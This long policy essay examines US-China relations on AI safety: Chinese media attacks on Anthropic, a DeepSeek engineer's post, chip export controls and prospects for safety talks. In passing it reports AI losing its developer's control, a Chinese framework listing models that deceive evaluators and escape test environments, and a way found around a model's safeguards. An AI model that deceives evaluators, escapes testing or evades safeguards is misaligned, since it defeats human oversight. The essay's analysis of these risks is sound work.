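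On Weibo, a Chinese social network, state-led channels promoted a hashtag about OpenAI losing control of its model. They probably did so out of national pride, since they also promoted one about Hugging Face turning to a Chinese model for help. Still, anyone who read the first hashtag learned that a leading developer can lose control of an AI system, which American safety researchers have been warning people about. Chinese outlets seem willing to pass on such a warning as news of an American failure, but they attack it when it is tied to a demand that China have fewer chips.

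### Liu Shengyu's post

Engineers matter to the argument because they would have to carry out most safety measures. The most discussed evidence about their views is a blog post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher. Zhang translates the post and examines it at length. Liu writes kernels, the low-level programs that make AI chips calculate efficiently. He published the post on WeChat in mid-September, just after DeepSeek released its V4.1-Flash model.

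Much of it is about losing his craft. Liu expects AI to write kernels as well as he does within six months to a year, and imagines then working as a kind of pilot for software agents. He carries on because he thinks that if he slacked off or sabotaged a model's training, other companies' models would still improve and end his career. He writes that he has no choice but to join "the cruel arms race" when everyone is so intent on destroying themselves.

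He then describes two possible futures. In one, which he calls communism, AI raises everyone's standard of living. The other resembles the video game *Cyberpunk 2077*, with a few technology companies holding most of the resources and everyone else left with weak AI. He asks readers to guess which would follow if Anthropic controlled the most advanced AI forever. He does not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to supply such AI openly and cheaply, and here he makes his comparison with Hitler and the atomic bomb, which he admits is dramatic. He says he stays at DeepSeek because it publishes its models. ABC Color's *Un ingeniero de la china DeepSeek alerta contra la concentración* (2026) adds that he feared concentration would make it harder and harder for people to rise in society.

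The post drew more than 100,000 views in two days, according to the South Korean SBS report *중 딥시크 개발자 "앤트로픽의 AI 장악은 히틀러의 원자탄 선점"*. In a follow-up post, Liu said that he had not set out to write about disliking Anthropic and that the views were his own, not his employer's. DeepSeek did not endorse the original post, but as of 18 September it had not asked him to remove it.

Readers on Zhihu and Xiaohongshu, two sites where Chinese technologists gather, overwhelmingly supported him. Some called Anthropic "techno-fascist" and dismissed Amodei's talk of major risks as tired alarmism. This troubles Zhang because these readers have closer contact with American AI researchers than anyone else in China, and they are starting to conclude that anti-Chinese ideology is the Americans' only motive.

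She also recounts a conversation at a machine-learning conference in Seoul that summer with a Chinese attendee who had worked around AI for years. She told him that Amodei sincerely prefers democracy to authoritarian rule and therefore wants democracies to dominate a technology that multiplies national power. He found this too simple to be the whole explanation.

Comments under a viral post are a poor guide to what a profession thinks, and in China censorship distorts them further. Liu himself cut short his description of the communist future because he feared censors would block it. An engineer who thought Amodei had a point about the dangers might well have kept quiet that week.

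### State media or Anthropic's own policies?

Chinese engineers distrusted Anthropic well before the coverage of 2026. GenAI Assembling's *Why is Anthropic's CEO so hostile towards DeepSeek and Chinese AI?* recounts the reaction to Amodei's January 2025 essay on DeepSeek and export controls. Anthropic had a considerable following among Chinese AI practitioners until then, but almost overnight many of them declared publicly that they had lost their basic respect for him and his company. Other readers argued with the essay on its merits. One Chinese engineer, whose reply appeared as Geopolitechs' *The Global Diffusion of AI Is Now Irreversible*, said that any team with enough money and engineering skill could have done what DeepSeek did, because falling costs and known methods made the result predictable.

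Anthropic gave further grounds for hostility when it banned Chinese-owned companies, and again in February 2026 when it accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month* repeats these figures. Chinese commentators responded with a proverb about a thief crying thief, arguing that Anthropic had trained its own models on internet data scraped without permission. According to ChinaTalk's *China Reacts to Anthropic-DoW*, the accusation added to the ill feeling from the ban.

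In that dispute, Anthropic claimed that it could trace queries to individual researchers at Chinese laboratories, which would have bothered engineers in particular. A columnist at the news site Guancha called this the best possible advertisement for open models, which people can run without anyone watching. Some American journalists were about as harsh on the company's monitoring. Gizmodo's *The AI Cold War Just Got Chillier* refers to "inconspicuous spyware".

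Specialists can also find the containment argument by reading Amodei's work themselves. A dry and broadly accurate analysis from a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai describes one of his policy essays as a plan for a trusted coalition of America and its allies that would share AI supplies and tighten chip controls.

Liu's own complaints are about price, openness and the concentration of power, and they extend to OpenAI, which has also blocked users in China. He works for a competitor that Anthropic accused, so he has reasons for resentment that are unrelated to CCTV. State media may still have influenced him, since people rarely know where their attitudes come from. The two causes are also hard to separate because the American company that has done most to restrict China is the one that Chinese outlets attack most. But the anger of January 2025 came before the hostile coverage, and Anthropic's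 policies better explain the engineers' attitudes.

Coverage probably matters more to people who will never read Anthropic's papers, including most of the public and many officials outside technology ministries. A later section covers experiments on Chinese public opinion, but there is little direct evidence about the officials.

### Do the warnings lose credibility?

The argument assumes that people disbelieve those they distrust. Liu doesn't fit this well. He distrusts Anthropic intensely but believes much of what the company says about where AI is heading. In his second post, he listed recursive self-improvement among the developments still to come and said he was optimistic about what AI would be able to do.

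Yang, Liu and Osawa report in *Anthropic's Mythos Spooked DeepSeek, Prompting Its $7.4 Billion Fundraising* that DeepSeek took Anthropic's claims about Mythos seriously enough to raise money. Chinese developers released 16 models in the month when Amodei was asking everyone to slow down. Developers who dismissed Anthropic's claims would have had less reason to hurry, though the companies also had ordinary commercial reasons to release models.

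Chinese standards-setters also recognize the dangers. The framework they published in mid-September lists models that deceive their evaluators and models that escape test environments, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. Kendra Schaefer, who follows Chinese technology policy at the consultancy Trivium, argues in Trivium China Podcast's *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that Beijing takes the risk seriously but will not accept that China's own progress is the problem.

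The damage to credibility is real but narrower than the argument claims. Chinese readers have largely stopped believing that Anthropic means well, and many therefore reject its remedies, but there is much less evidence that they reject its findings. Distrust of Anthropic's motives would still hurt a cooperative slowdown, which depends on each side believing that the other would slow down. It could also hurt an incident channel if an urgent message rested on Anthropic's word alone and the official on duty in Beijing suspected a trick, though this is conjecture because nobody has tested that case.

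### Do concessions become harder to defend?

A Chinese official who proposed a limit on training runs after weeks of such articles might have to explain to colleagues why he was helping Anthropic. The nearest thing to evidence for this is again the Yuyuan Tantian article, which set conditions for the coming talks and, by publishing them, made them more embarrassing to drop. It demanded that Washington first prove that its AI companies were subject to the same safety, disclosure and audit rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Rebukes Anthropic, Sets Terms for Key US-China AI Dialogue* (2026).

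Chinese officials either dropped the article's condition or had never adopted it. They met the Americans about three weeks later and agreed to keep talking, although the Trump administration had just rejected the idea of regulating AI at all. However, the article applied the condition to "substantive" discussions, so its author could claim that the first meeting didn't count.

Official suspicion also predates the campaign. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, told the Los Angeles Times that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal to limit a capability as a trap (*Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*, 2026). He was describing a pattern from the Biden years, when Anthropic received little attention in the Chinese press.

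There is no well-documented case of a Chinese official or scientist who suffered for taking an American warning seriously. But an official who quietly abandons an idea leaves no record, and Chinese institutions do not publicize such penalties. This part of the argument is plausible, but it is almost entirely conjecture.

### Do American opponents of talks gain an argument?

The hostile articles could also weaken support for cooperation in Washington. Foreign editors often attribute an outlet's words to its government. Bloomberg's headline described "China" as rebuking Anthropic and setting terms, though the source was a social media account. An American senator who reads only the headline could fairly ask why his government should negotiate about safety with people who call safety a pretext.

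American sceptics who think that China is stealing the models, however, already have a stronger reason than a Global Times editorial to oppose sharing test methods with it. American agencies named six Chinese companies in their distillation advisory of 8 September and judged that Beijing was probably aware of the copying, according to The Straits Times' *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from Anthropic that month, put the chance that China has spies inside OpenAI and Anthropic at 90 percent. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, called the claim irresponsible, according to Antena 3's *„China deja are spioni” în laboratoarele de AI ale SUA*.

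The editorials also came too late to have caused much of this opposition. In May Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI policy centre in Washington, told the Los Angeles Times that American policymakers gave almost no support to formal talks with China on governing AI. Chow (2026), in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, reports former officials' view that talks would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities. Hostile coverage would not weaken this argument, which some American supporters of talks make, because Washington would want that insight whatever Chinese newspapers printed. The influence of the Chinese articles on the American debate is a guess until a prominent opponent of the talks bases an argument on them.

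### Contact between laboratories and scientists

Any harm from hostile coverage should appear first in unofficial dialogue, because scientists can decline an invitation if they fear trouble at home or no longer trust the hosts, whereas governments can order their diplomats to attend. Unofficial dialogue is also important because the official talks have so far involved little of the private sector, which has most of the technical knowledge.

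The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which brings together senior Chinese and Western scientists. They met at Oxford in 2023, in Beijing and Venice in 2024, and in Shanghai from 22 to 25 July 2025. Participants in Beijing agreed on red lines that AI developers should not cross. *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, published in Noema, sets out proposals from the series for developers to show their own governments that their systems stay within such lines, and for experts and safety authorities to set up incident reporting. In Shanghai, the eminent computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao joined others in calling for cooperation against misaligned AI, meaning systems that pursue aims their makers did not intend. As of March 2026, the organisers' website listed no meeting for that year. If the series had already paused by then, articles published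 in August and September could not have caused the break.

Joint scientific writing continued too. Bengio, Clare and Prunkl (2026) led more than 100 experts in reviewing the evidence on risks for the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. The United Nations, the OECD, the European Union and 29 countries nominated its advisory panel. China backed the report. The United States refused to, according to Equitable Futures' *Disappointed But Not Surprised* (2026).

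A participant writes in Geopolitechs' *Is Mythos Restarting U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue?* that experts and companies kept meeting through 2025 and early 2026 while the official talks stalled. He was struck most by how differently the two sides understood the term "AI safety". At one such meeting, which the Carnegie Endowment hosted in Singapore in April 2026, a representative of a Chinese think tank pressed Anthropic's staff for access to Mythos. They refused, and the White House National Security Council reacted with alarm, according to TelecomLive's *'Chinese request' to Anthropic for the AI model that has scared banks*, which summarises a New York Times report. American officials believed that Beijing had almost certainly approved the request. If they were right, the Chinese government was then still willing to let its experts deal directly with the American company it had most reason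 to resent. The episode probably made similar meetings harder to arrange in Washington, for reasons unrelated to press coverage.

In May a group of American and British AI specialists spent nine days visiting Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax, Z.ai and Alibaba. One of the visitors writes in Lingua Sinica's *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* that technical staff were eager to exchange knowledge. The Beijing News gave the visit less warm coverage, quoting an unnamed source who thought the hosts had more practical experience than their guests and who valued the visit as a way to promote Chinese models abroad. He still rated the technical practice of OpenAI and Anthropic above China's.

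At the World AI Conference in Shanghai in July, Xi Jinping said AI should be "a symphony of international cooperation", as quoted in Chatham House's *What the UK should learn from Kimi K3* (2026). He also promised to work with Africa, Latin America and Southeast Asia through a new World AI Cooperation Organization. He was seeking support from countries outside the American camp, but he did not reject cooperation with foreigners. The United States took part only at working level in the UN's AI dialogue that summer, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide*.

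American companies were meanwhile narrowing their own plans. Fox Business' *OpenAI backs creation of global AI governance body led by the U.S* reports that in May Chris Lehane of OpenAI supported an American-led body that would include China and be modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A month later, after a lunch with G7 leaders, he described a forum for "the different democratic countries". According to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models*, he said its purpose was to agree standards that would keep those countries' access to frontier models open, and he did not cite Chinese editorials as a reason.

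The contacts after mid-September are the most useful test because they followed the harshest articles. On 23 September Amodei addressed the UN Security Council, where China holds a permanent seat, and proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. He also asked for common global standards for testing models, according to dpa-AFX's *OpenAI, Anthropic Chiefs Brief Security Council On AI Concerns* (2026). But a speech to diplomats is limited contact, and it shows little about whether Chinese engineers would work with his company.

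In October a delegation from Concordia AI, a safety organisation based in Beijing, visited OpenAI's headquarters in San Francisco and briefed technical staff on China's approach to AI safety. A month earlier, China Daily had accused OpenAI's chief executive of taking part in a scheme against China. Maxwell (2026) reports in *Chinese AI Safety Group Visits Bay Area to Discuss Risks* that the delegation also met technology companies in New York and Washington and attended an invitation-only conference in Berkeley. Google DeepMind has joined discussions that Concordia hosted. Anthropic, the main target of the coverage, did not respond to requests for comment, so it is unclear whether it still has such contacts.

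Concordia exists to hold these conversations, so it would be among the last Chinese organisations to stop. A visit by DeepSeek's engineers to Anthropic would be much stronger evidence that the coverage had done no harm. Still, the Americans' questions to the delegation are informative. One was whether China would consider slowing down if the United States did, and another was how seriously Chinese companies and researchers took the risks. Someone who relied on the September editorials would have struggled to answer either question.

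## The view that chip controls and rivalry are the real obstacle

Whether China would slow down if the United States did is still hypothetical, because the American president opposes slowing down. The day after Amodei published his essay, Trump said that America was leading China and that "whoever wins AI, wins", according to *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026), an Associated Press report in Business Standard. On one view, the hostile articles in Chinese state media are only a symptom of this contest. Both governments expect AI to bring economic and military power. Washington restricts China's access to advanced chips, Beijing tries to stop needing them, and Chinese editors write about a conflict that would exist without their articles. The analyst Lizzi C. Lee told the same reporters that each country wants "to make sure the other side cannot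 establish a tech chokepoint over them". If this view is right, politer editorials would change little, and anyone who wants cooperation on safety should look first at the two governments' chip policies.

### Licensed sales of the H200

In January 2026, the United States loosened its control on sales to China of the H200, then Nvidia's second most powerful AI chip. Officials had previously presumed that they would refuse any application to sell it there. Under *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), a rule from the Commerce Department's export control office, the Bureau of Industry and Security, they now judge each application separately. A seller must show that the sale will not delay chips for American customers, and it may ship to China and Macau at most half as many as it has shipped to customers in the United States. The buyer must screen anyone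 who uses the chips remotely. An independent American laboratory tests a sample from each shipment, and the United States collects a 25 percent tariff when the chips pass through the country on their way to China.

The rule's opening paragraph refers to the need to maintain American "technological superiority". According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, its head, Jeffrey Kessler, also gave a commercial reason, saying that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The rule's conditions concern supply, customers and hardware, and do not cover how a Chinese buyer tests its models for dangerous behaviour.

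Beijing responded by keeping most of the chips out. That same week, Chinese customs officers told agents that H200s could not enter the country, and officials warned technology companies to buy them only when necessary, according to a Reuters report relayed in TradingPedia's *China Moves to Halt Nvidia H200 Shipments Amid Intensifying Chip Tensions* (2026). Reuters' sources did not know whether Beijing wanted to protect Chinese chipmakers or gain leverage over Washington. After the May summit, Trump said that China "chose not to" approve purchases because it wanted to develop its own chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump says China is blocking Nvidia H200 purchases despite US approval*. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* mentions that Beijing also worried that chips routed through American territory might arrive with hidden vulnerabilities.

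In July Kessler told Congress that only a "very small quantity" of H200s had reached mainland China and Hong Kong (Quaggin, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*, 2026). Beijing began approving imports case by case in August, but most of each company's allowance had to stay outside the mainland (James, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, 2026). Sales then picked up, and Nvidia sold Chinese customers $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips of the H200's generation in the quarter ending 25 October. But by mid-November it had stopped shipping them without explaining why, and about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting permission to enter the mainland, according to *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (Financial Express, 2026).

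Beijing turned away chips that its own companies had ordered in large numbers, so a shortage of chips can't be the whole grievance. The episode fits better with a fear of dependence, because a government that expects its rival to cut off supplies has reason to prefer domestic chips, even if they are worse.

### Renting chips abroad

Before November 2026, American controls applied mainly to shipments, so Chinese companies could still rent Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in Southeast Asia. The bureau had advised that selling computing capacity was not an export, because the seller sends the customer no hardware, software or technology, as WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. In Hindustan Times' *US curbs open up to scrutiny key pathway Chinese AI labs use*, Ryan Fedasiuk of the Foundation for American Innovation cites a White House statement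 that Moonshot trained its Kimi K3 model on Nvidia servers in Thailand.

The Commerce Department announced a rule on 16 November to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), anyone who knowingly sends advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world needs a licence if the centre gives Chinese-owned companies access to more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of computing power. Data centres that share work count together, so an operator cannot avoid the requirement by splitting a job between two buildings.

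Twelve million units is the maximum output of about 750 H200s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Training a frontier model takes many times that many chips. The rule also covers chips already installed, so an operator needs a licence to start renting them to a Chinese company above the threshold. Operators who were doing so before the rule have 90 days from 19 November, when it took effect, to get one. The main exclusion is computing used only for commercial recommendations, such as an online shop's suggestions to customers.

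A separate part of the rule requires licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where American officials see a higher risk that buyers will pass the chips on to China. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) also lists the United Arab Emirates. American-owned recipients in the first five countries are exempt if the parties file monthly reports.

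China's Commerce and Foreign Ministries both objected the next day. The Commerce Ministry accused Washington of abusing export controls and interfering in China's trade with other countries. It threatened countermeasures "should the US side insist on going its own way" but also asked for consultation, according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors*. The Foreign Ministry's spokesman called the rule "economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" (applying US law abroad).

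Chen Hong, an academic in Shanghai, argues in Global Times' *Chinese FM slams new US rule curbing China's access to AI chips* that the exemption for American companies shows commercial interests also shaped the rule. He has a point, because an American cloud company in Malaysia avoids a licence that its Malaysian competitor needs. But the worldwide limit still prevents the American company from selling large amounts of computing to Chinese customers.

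### Access to American models

The June order that led Anthropic to take Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline was legally more novel than the chip rules, because the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself, as opposed to its weights or source code, as controlled technology. According to Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026), the department sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use the models. An American company had reportedly warned officials that researchers had found a way around the models' safeguards, exposing powerful hacking abilities. One of the letter's legal grounds was the risk that foreign military intelligence services would use the models.

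On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners from the licence requirement for Mythos. Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026) then reported, in a few neutral paragraphs, that Washington had lifted the controls on both Mythos and Fable. The National Law Review's *Choosing Between U.S. and Chinese AI Models* describes a narrower change, with Fable returning on 1 July and Mythos still limited to approved American institutions.

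Beijing seems to have said little officially about the order. Anthropic had already shut out Chinese-owned companies, so China had little access to lose. French President Emmanuel Macron complained more strongly in public. At a G7 lunch with Trump, he warned that if America could "turn off the switch" overnight, it would damage both the economies that rely on its AI and the companies that sell it. Fear of depending on American technology evidently has sources other than Chinese state media.

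Distillation is the other way Chinese developers can benefit from American models. The White House announced measures against it in April, and American agencies followed in September with the advisory that China's Commerce Ministry rejected a day later.

### Washington's resistance to limits

Trump and his officials have said they want to stay ahead of China. In November he told Fox News that the United States might sell China Blackwell chips in two or three years, once they were no longer the most advanced, according to Head Topics' *Trump and Xi Show Warmth at APEC*, which compiles Singaporean news reports. China would then have better chips but remain about as far behind. After the Shenzhen summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argued that American laboratories must keep their advantage to counter dangerous Chinese uses of AI, according to TechRadar's *US government says Trump and Xi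 both believe humans should always be*.

Trump's opponents might not be more flexible. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, accused the Commerce Department of doing too little to keep advanced chips from China. A bill introduced in Congress in April would also restrict sales of chipmaking equipment. The laboratories use similar language. Amodei has warned about a Chinese lead, and OpenAI has proposed a forum for democratic countries.

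This is the strongest support for the view that rivalry is the real obstacle. Even if Chinese newspapers had welcomed Amodei's essay and Beijing had offered to limit training runs, the offer would have gone to a president who had already rejected a slowdown. No change in Chinese coverage would have made the American government willing to accept the limit.

The narrowness of the American lead also makes agreement harder. In May 2026, government evaluators judged one DeepSeek model about eight months behind the American frontier. In July they found a model from Z.ai, another Chinese developer, comparable to an American one released about six months earlier. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official now at the Council on Foreign Relations, thinks this narrow gap complicates any talks on cooperation. VOA reported that he told a panel that America is ahead, but that China is close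 enough to believe it can catch up. Both countries may then fear a pause, America because it could lose its lead and China because it could be stuck in second place.

McGuire thought the limited results of the September summit may be close to the most that the current relationship allows, though he also thought dialogue could help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence. His judgement is an informed guess about the relationship as it stood that autumn, with those leaders and that gap. It suggests that improving the tone of the press would achieve little on its own.

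### Does the hostility follow the controls?

Official Chinese objections have followed American measures very quickly. The table shows four cases.

| American measure | Date | First reply by China's Commerce Ministry |
|---|---|---|
| Guidance against using Huawei's Ascend chips | 12 May 2025 | 15 May 2025 |
| Import ban on new Chinese robots and power inverters | 28 July 2026 | 30 July 2026 |
| Joint advisory on distillation | 8 September 2026 | 9 September 2026 |
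| Rule on renting advanced chips abroad | 16 November 2026 | 17 November 2026 |

The wording has also changed little. In May 2025 a Foreign Ministry spokesman accused Washington of having "overstretched the concept of national security" and abused export controls, according to Xinhua's *China urges U.S. to stop suppression of Chinese tech enterprises, AI industry* (2025). A colleague used almost the same words about the rule of November 2026. The Commerce Ministry made the same charge about the robot ban, which was only partly about AI, according to Lee's *China warns of retaliation if US sticks with robot ban* (2026). This language therefore predates the main attacks on Anthropic by a year, and the ministries use it in trade disputes generally.

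Four cases are too few to establish a rule, and a ministry's prompt reply to a foreign restriction is partly routine. The four cases are also objections to American policy, whereas the harshest articles about Anthropic accuse the company itself of bad faith. Those articles usually followed something Anthropic had published.

Global Times's report on the November rule helps separate the two kinds of hostility. Amodei had asked Washington to crack down on remote access two months before the rule, so the paper could easily have presented it as his work. Instead, it blamed pressure from Congress and a power struggle between American departments, and did not mention Anthropic. One report isn't conclusive, but it suggests that American controls explain the general grievance better than they explain why Anthropic became a target.

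### Talks after the November rule

The Shenzhen summit suggests that chip controls do not prevent dialogue. Trump and Xi met for an hour on 19 November, the day new US restrictions on AI chips took effect, although the Straits Times' *China warns US of retaliation over new AI chip restrictions* had suggested that the disagreement might affect the coming AI talks. Xi spoke of managing differences and had met Trump at the airport, which he had not done for any other foreign leader since taking power, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). China's readout called for more coordination on AI safety and did not mention chips, Head Topics reported.

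A major new control therefore did not stop the leaders from meeting or from discussing AI risk, although Beijing has broken off other security talks in disputes over Taiwan. This does not show that controls are harmless, for two reasons. A truce in the trade war was due to expire on 10 January 2027, so both leaders had reason to stay on good terms whatever they thought about AI. The 90-day grace period also meant that, until mid-February, Chinese companies stood to lose little of the computing they already rented. Beijing was reacting to an announcement, and may react differently when the companies lose access.

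The controls probably do more damage to demanding kinds of cooperation. A mutual limit on training would require China to let foreigners learn where its advanced chips are and what they are used for. Washington has used such information to cut off supplies, and it has reportedly hidden trackers in some chip shipments to catch smuggling, according to The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026). Chinese security officials would have reason to fear that an inspector counting chips for a safety agreement was also gathering evidence for the next export rule.

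Incident reports raise a similar problem, because a full account of an accident might reveal how a laboratory trained its model. The White House publicly identified the Thai servers behind Kimi K3 and then restricted that route, so a Chinese company in the same position might prefer to say less. This is an inference from the two governments' incentives, and no such report has yet tested it.

### Whether words shape the controls

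Rivalry and hostile language can also intensify each other, and the best example comes from Washington. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on 12 November, after reports about his relationship with Alice Huang, a former executive at Megaspeed. Megaspeed, a Singapore company that runs data centres in Malaysia, had bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips in two years and denies diverting any to China. Nvidia had lobbied against limits on remote access, and the new rule came four days after Jensen Huang resigned.

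Fedasiuk says American officials first considered controlling computing power in the mid-2000s, but he thinks the Huang affair obviously made the government more willing to act. Bessent had also complained about delays at the Commerce Department, which said the Treasury and the National Security Council had directed the writing of the rule. The spy scandal in the American press thus helped turn an old proposal into policy, and Beijing responded to the policy with threats.

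This undermines the idea that coverage is only a symptom. Accusations, presumably including Chinese ones, can change what a government is willing to do. But no Chinese editorial about Anthropic is known to have had a comparable effect on policy in Beijing or Washington.

### Controls as a safety measure

Supporters of chip controls deny that the controls obstruct safety. Amodei argues that a bigger American lead gives American laboratories time to be careful. If the government's estimates of a six-to-eight-month lead are right, a one-year slowdown in America alone would erase it. Supporters can reply that China kept the gap this small partly by renting American chips. That claim should soon be testable, because Chinese models ought to fall further behind if the rule works. Chen predicts instead that the controls will raise China's costs without capping its progress.

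The November rule could also help with verification, though that is not its purpose. It requires some sellers to report the type, quantity and computing power of the chips they send, and who will use them. Two governments that wanted to limit large training runs would need records of this kind. Washington now collects them to restrict China and has no arrangement to share them with Beijing.

Controls might also give Washington leverage, since it could relax them in return for Chinese commitments on safety. So far it has not used them this way. The January rule did not require any such commitment, and Trump tied possible Blackwell sales to the age of the chips rather than to China's conduct. Beijing's treatment of the H200 also suggests that offering access to older Nvidia chips would win few concessions, and fewer still as Chinese chips improved.

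## The view that Beijing's safety language is a bargaining tool

Chinese editors accuse Amodei of using safety as a cover for other aims, and several American and Taiwanese analysts suspect Beijing of the same. These analysts note that Chinese leaders talk about keeping AI under human control while Chinese laboratories release new models as fast as they can. On this view, Beijing uses safety talks to gain time, loosen export controls, win standing with developing countries and perhaps slow American laboratories while Chinese ones continue at full speed. Few sceptics make all four charges, and some are much better supported than others.

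### McGuire's argument

Chris McGuire makes the fullest written case for this view in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, which he wrote shortly before Trump and Xi met in Beijing in May 2026. He was the State Department's lead expert on arms control with Russia before he joined the National Security Council.

McGuire thinks Beijing's greatest fear is falling further behind the United States. He accepts that both countries would suffer if a terrorist used AI to build a biological weapon, but he thinks Chinese leaders care less about this danger than about closing a gap of about eight months, which they believe they can do. Closing it would bring military power and a larger share of the world market. He argues that a government with those priorities will treat a safety dialogue as a chance to get the technology it lacks.

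McGuire's main evidence is the first official meeting on AI, in Geneva in May 2024, where Chinese diplomats complained to American technical experts about chip controls. He also cites China's attitude to arms control, which leading Chinese military strategists have described as a "struggle" in which great powers protect their advantages. They have also blamed Soviet concessions for helping to bring down the Soviet Union. McGuire adds that China never went through anything like the Cuban missile crisis. Washington and Moscow had negotiated without result before the crisis, but within nine months of it they agreed on a hotline and a partial ban on nuclear tests.

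He concludes that no effective agreement is possible while China thinks it can catch up and does not fear punishment for cheating. He would still hold talks, but only about safety, while tightening export controls until the American lead grew to 18 or 24 months. He expects that Chinese leaders would then fear American AI enough to want limits on it, and would comply with an agreement because superior American models could be used to detect violations.

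McGuire's account of Beijing's motives is more convincing than his plan. If Chinese strategists believe that arms control protects whoever is ahead, a wider American lead should make them more suspicious of it. Kimmel, a former American diplomat, writes in *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* that the closer parallel to AI is nuclear weapons, where China appears to be racing for parity rather than negotiating from behind. McGuire says that nobody could verify an agreement today, so his plan depends on future American models detecting violations that inspectors cannot.

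### What happened in Geneva

Seth Center, who led the American delegation, gives a similar account of the 2024 meeting. In WVIA's *How the last U.S.-China talks on AI could inform this week's summit* (2026), he calls the Chinese officials professional and courteous but says they "decided to play for geopolitical advantage". Four attendees told the Los Angeles Times that the Chinese side dismissed runaway AI as an academic, almost theoretical worry.

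This is good evidence about Beijing's priorities in 2024 but weaker evidence of bad faith, because a government can worry about AI accidents even if it resents chip controls more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* attributes the stalled meeting to a more mundane cause, a mismatch between the political and technical delegates. Six months later, in Peru, the two presidents agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. McGuire calls that agreement sensible but probably unique, since he can think of no other military use of AI that both countries would willingly give up.

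Center himself thinks things have changed since Geneva. More Chinese researchers take the risks seriously, China's leaders discuss them more openly, and the country has gained confidence from having several capable models of its own. He still advises American negotiators to keep their expectations low and to "test, press and verify" whatever China agrees to.

### Did Beijing gain time or chips?

Kuo Yu-jen directs an institute of China studies at Taiwan's National Sun Yat-sen University. After the Shenzhen summit in November, he said that the year's three meetings between Trump and Xi had achieved the Communist Party's goal, to "keep dragging things out and keep talking", according to HeadTopics' *Xi gains strategic space as Trump touts pomp of third summit*. Kuo was describing summits that also covered trade and Taiwan, so applying his view to the AI talks extends it. His comments after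 the first meeting suggest that Washington was playing for time too. He said then that both capitals seemed more focused on preventing escalation than on resolving their disputes, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan should closely watch U.S. policy despite no stated changes* (2026).

A former Chinese Foreign Ministry official, Shen Weizhong, partly confirms Kuo's suspicion. He told the same reporters that Beijing has learned to fulfil its promises "step by step" rather than all at once. Holding something back gives it leverage if Washington turns tougher. But Beijing has promised very little on AI beyond talks, so it has little to hold back.

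If Beijing's aim in the AI talks was to loosen export controls, it has not succeeded. Washington's main concession, on H200 sales, came in January, four months before the two presidents agreed to restart the AI dialogue. After it resumed, Washington tightened the controls again. Beijing may still have had that aim. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) believes that China's delegates in Geneva wanted the controls lifted, and it warns Washington against any deal that trades chips for safety promises.

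The idea that Beijing uses safety language to slow American laboratories fits the record worst. To encourage a slowdown, Beijing could have praised Amodei's essay and promised to consider joining one, but its spokesman and newspapers criticised the essay. Center suggests instead that Beijing may see the debate within the United States as a "window of an opportunity" to sell Chinese models around the world without discussing their safety. That would be opportunism, which doesn't require safety language.

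### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's proposals for global governance give the sceptics' view more support. Xi put forward a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023, and in July 2025 China proposed a permanent body, the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Twenty-nine countries, including Russia, Pakistan, Indonesia, Kazakhstan and Laos, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, according to Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). The organisation will be based in Shanghai and is meant to keep AI "beneficial, safe and fair".

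The next day Xi presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). He offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training courses and seminars, according to *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026), a report in the Greek technology publication InfoCom. In the same speech, he asked the world to keep AI under human control and objected to "placing one country's security over that of others", evidently a complaint about American export controls. *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026), a column in The Korea Times, concludes that Beijing sees writing the rules as a source of geopolitical power.

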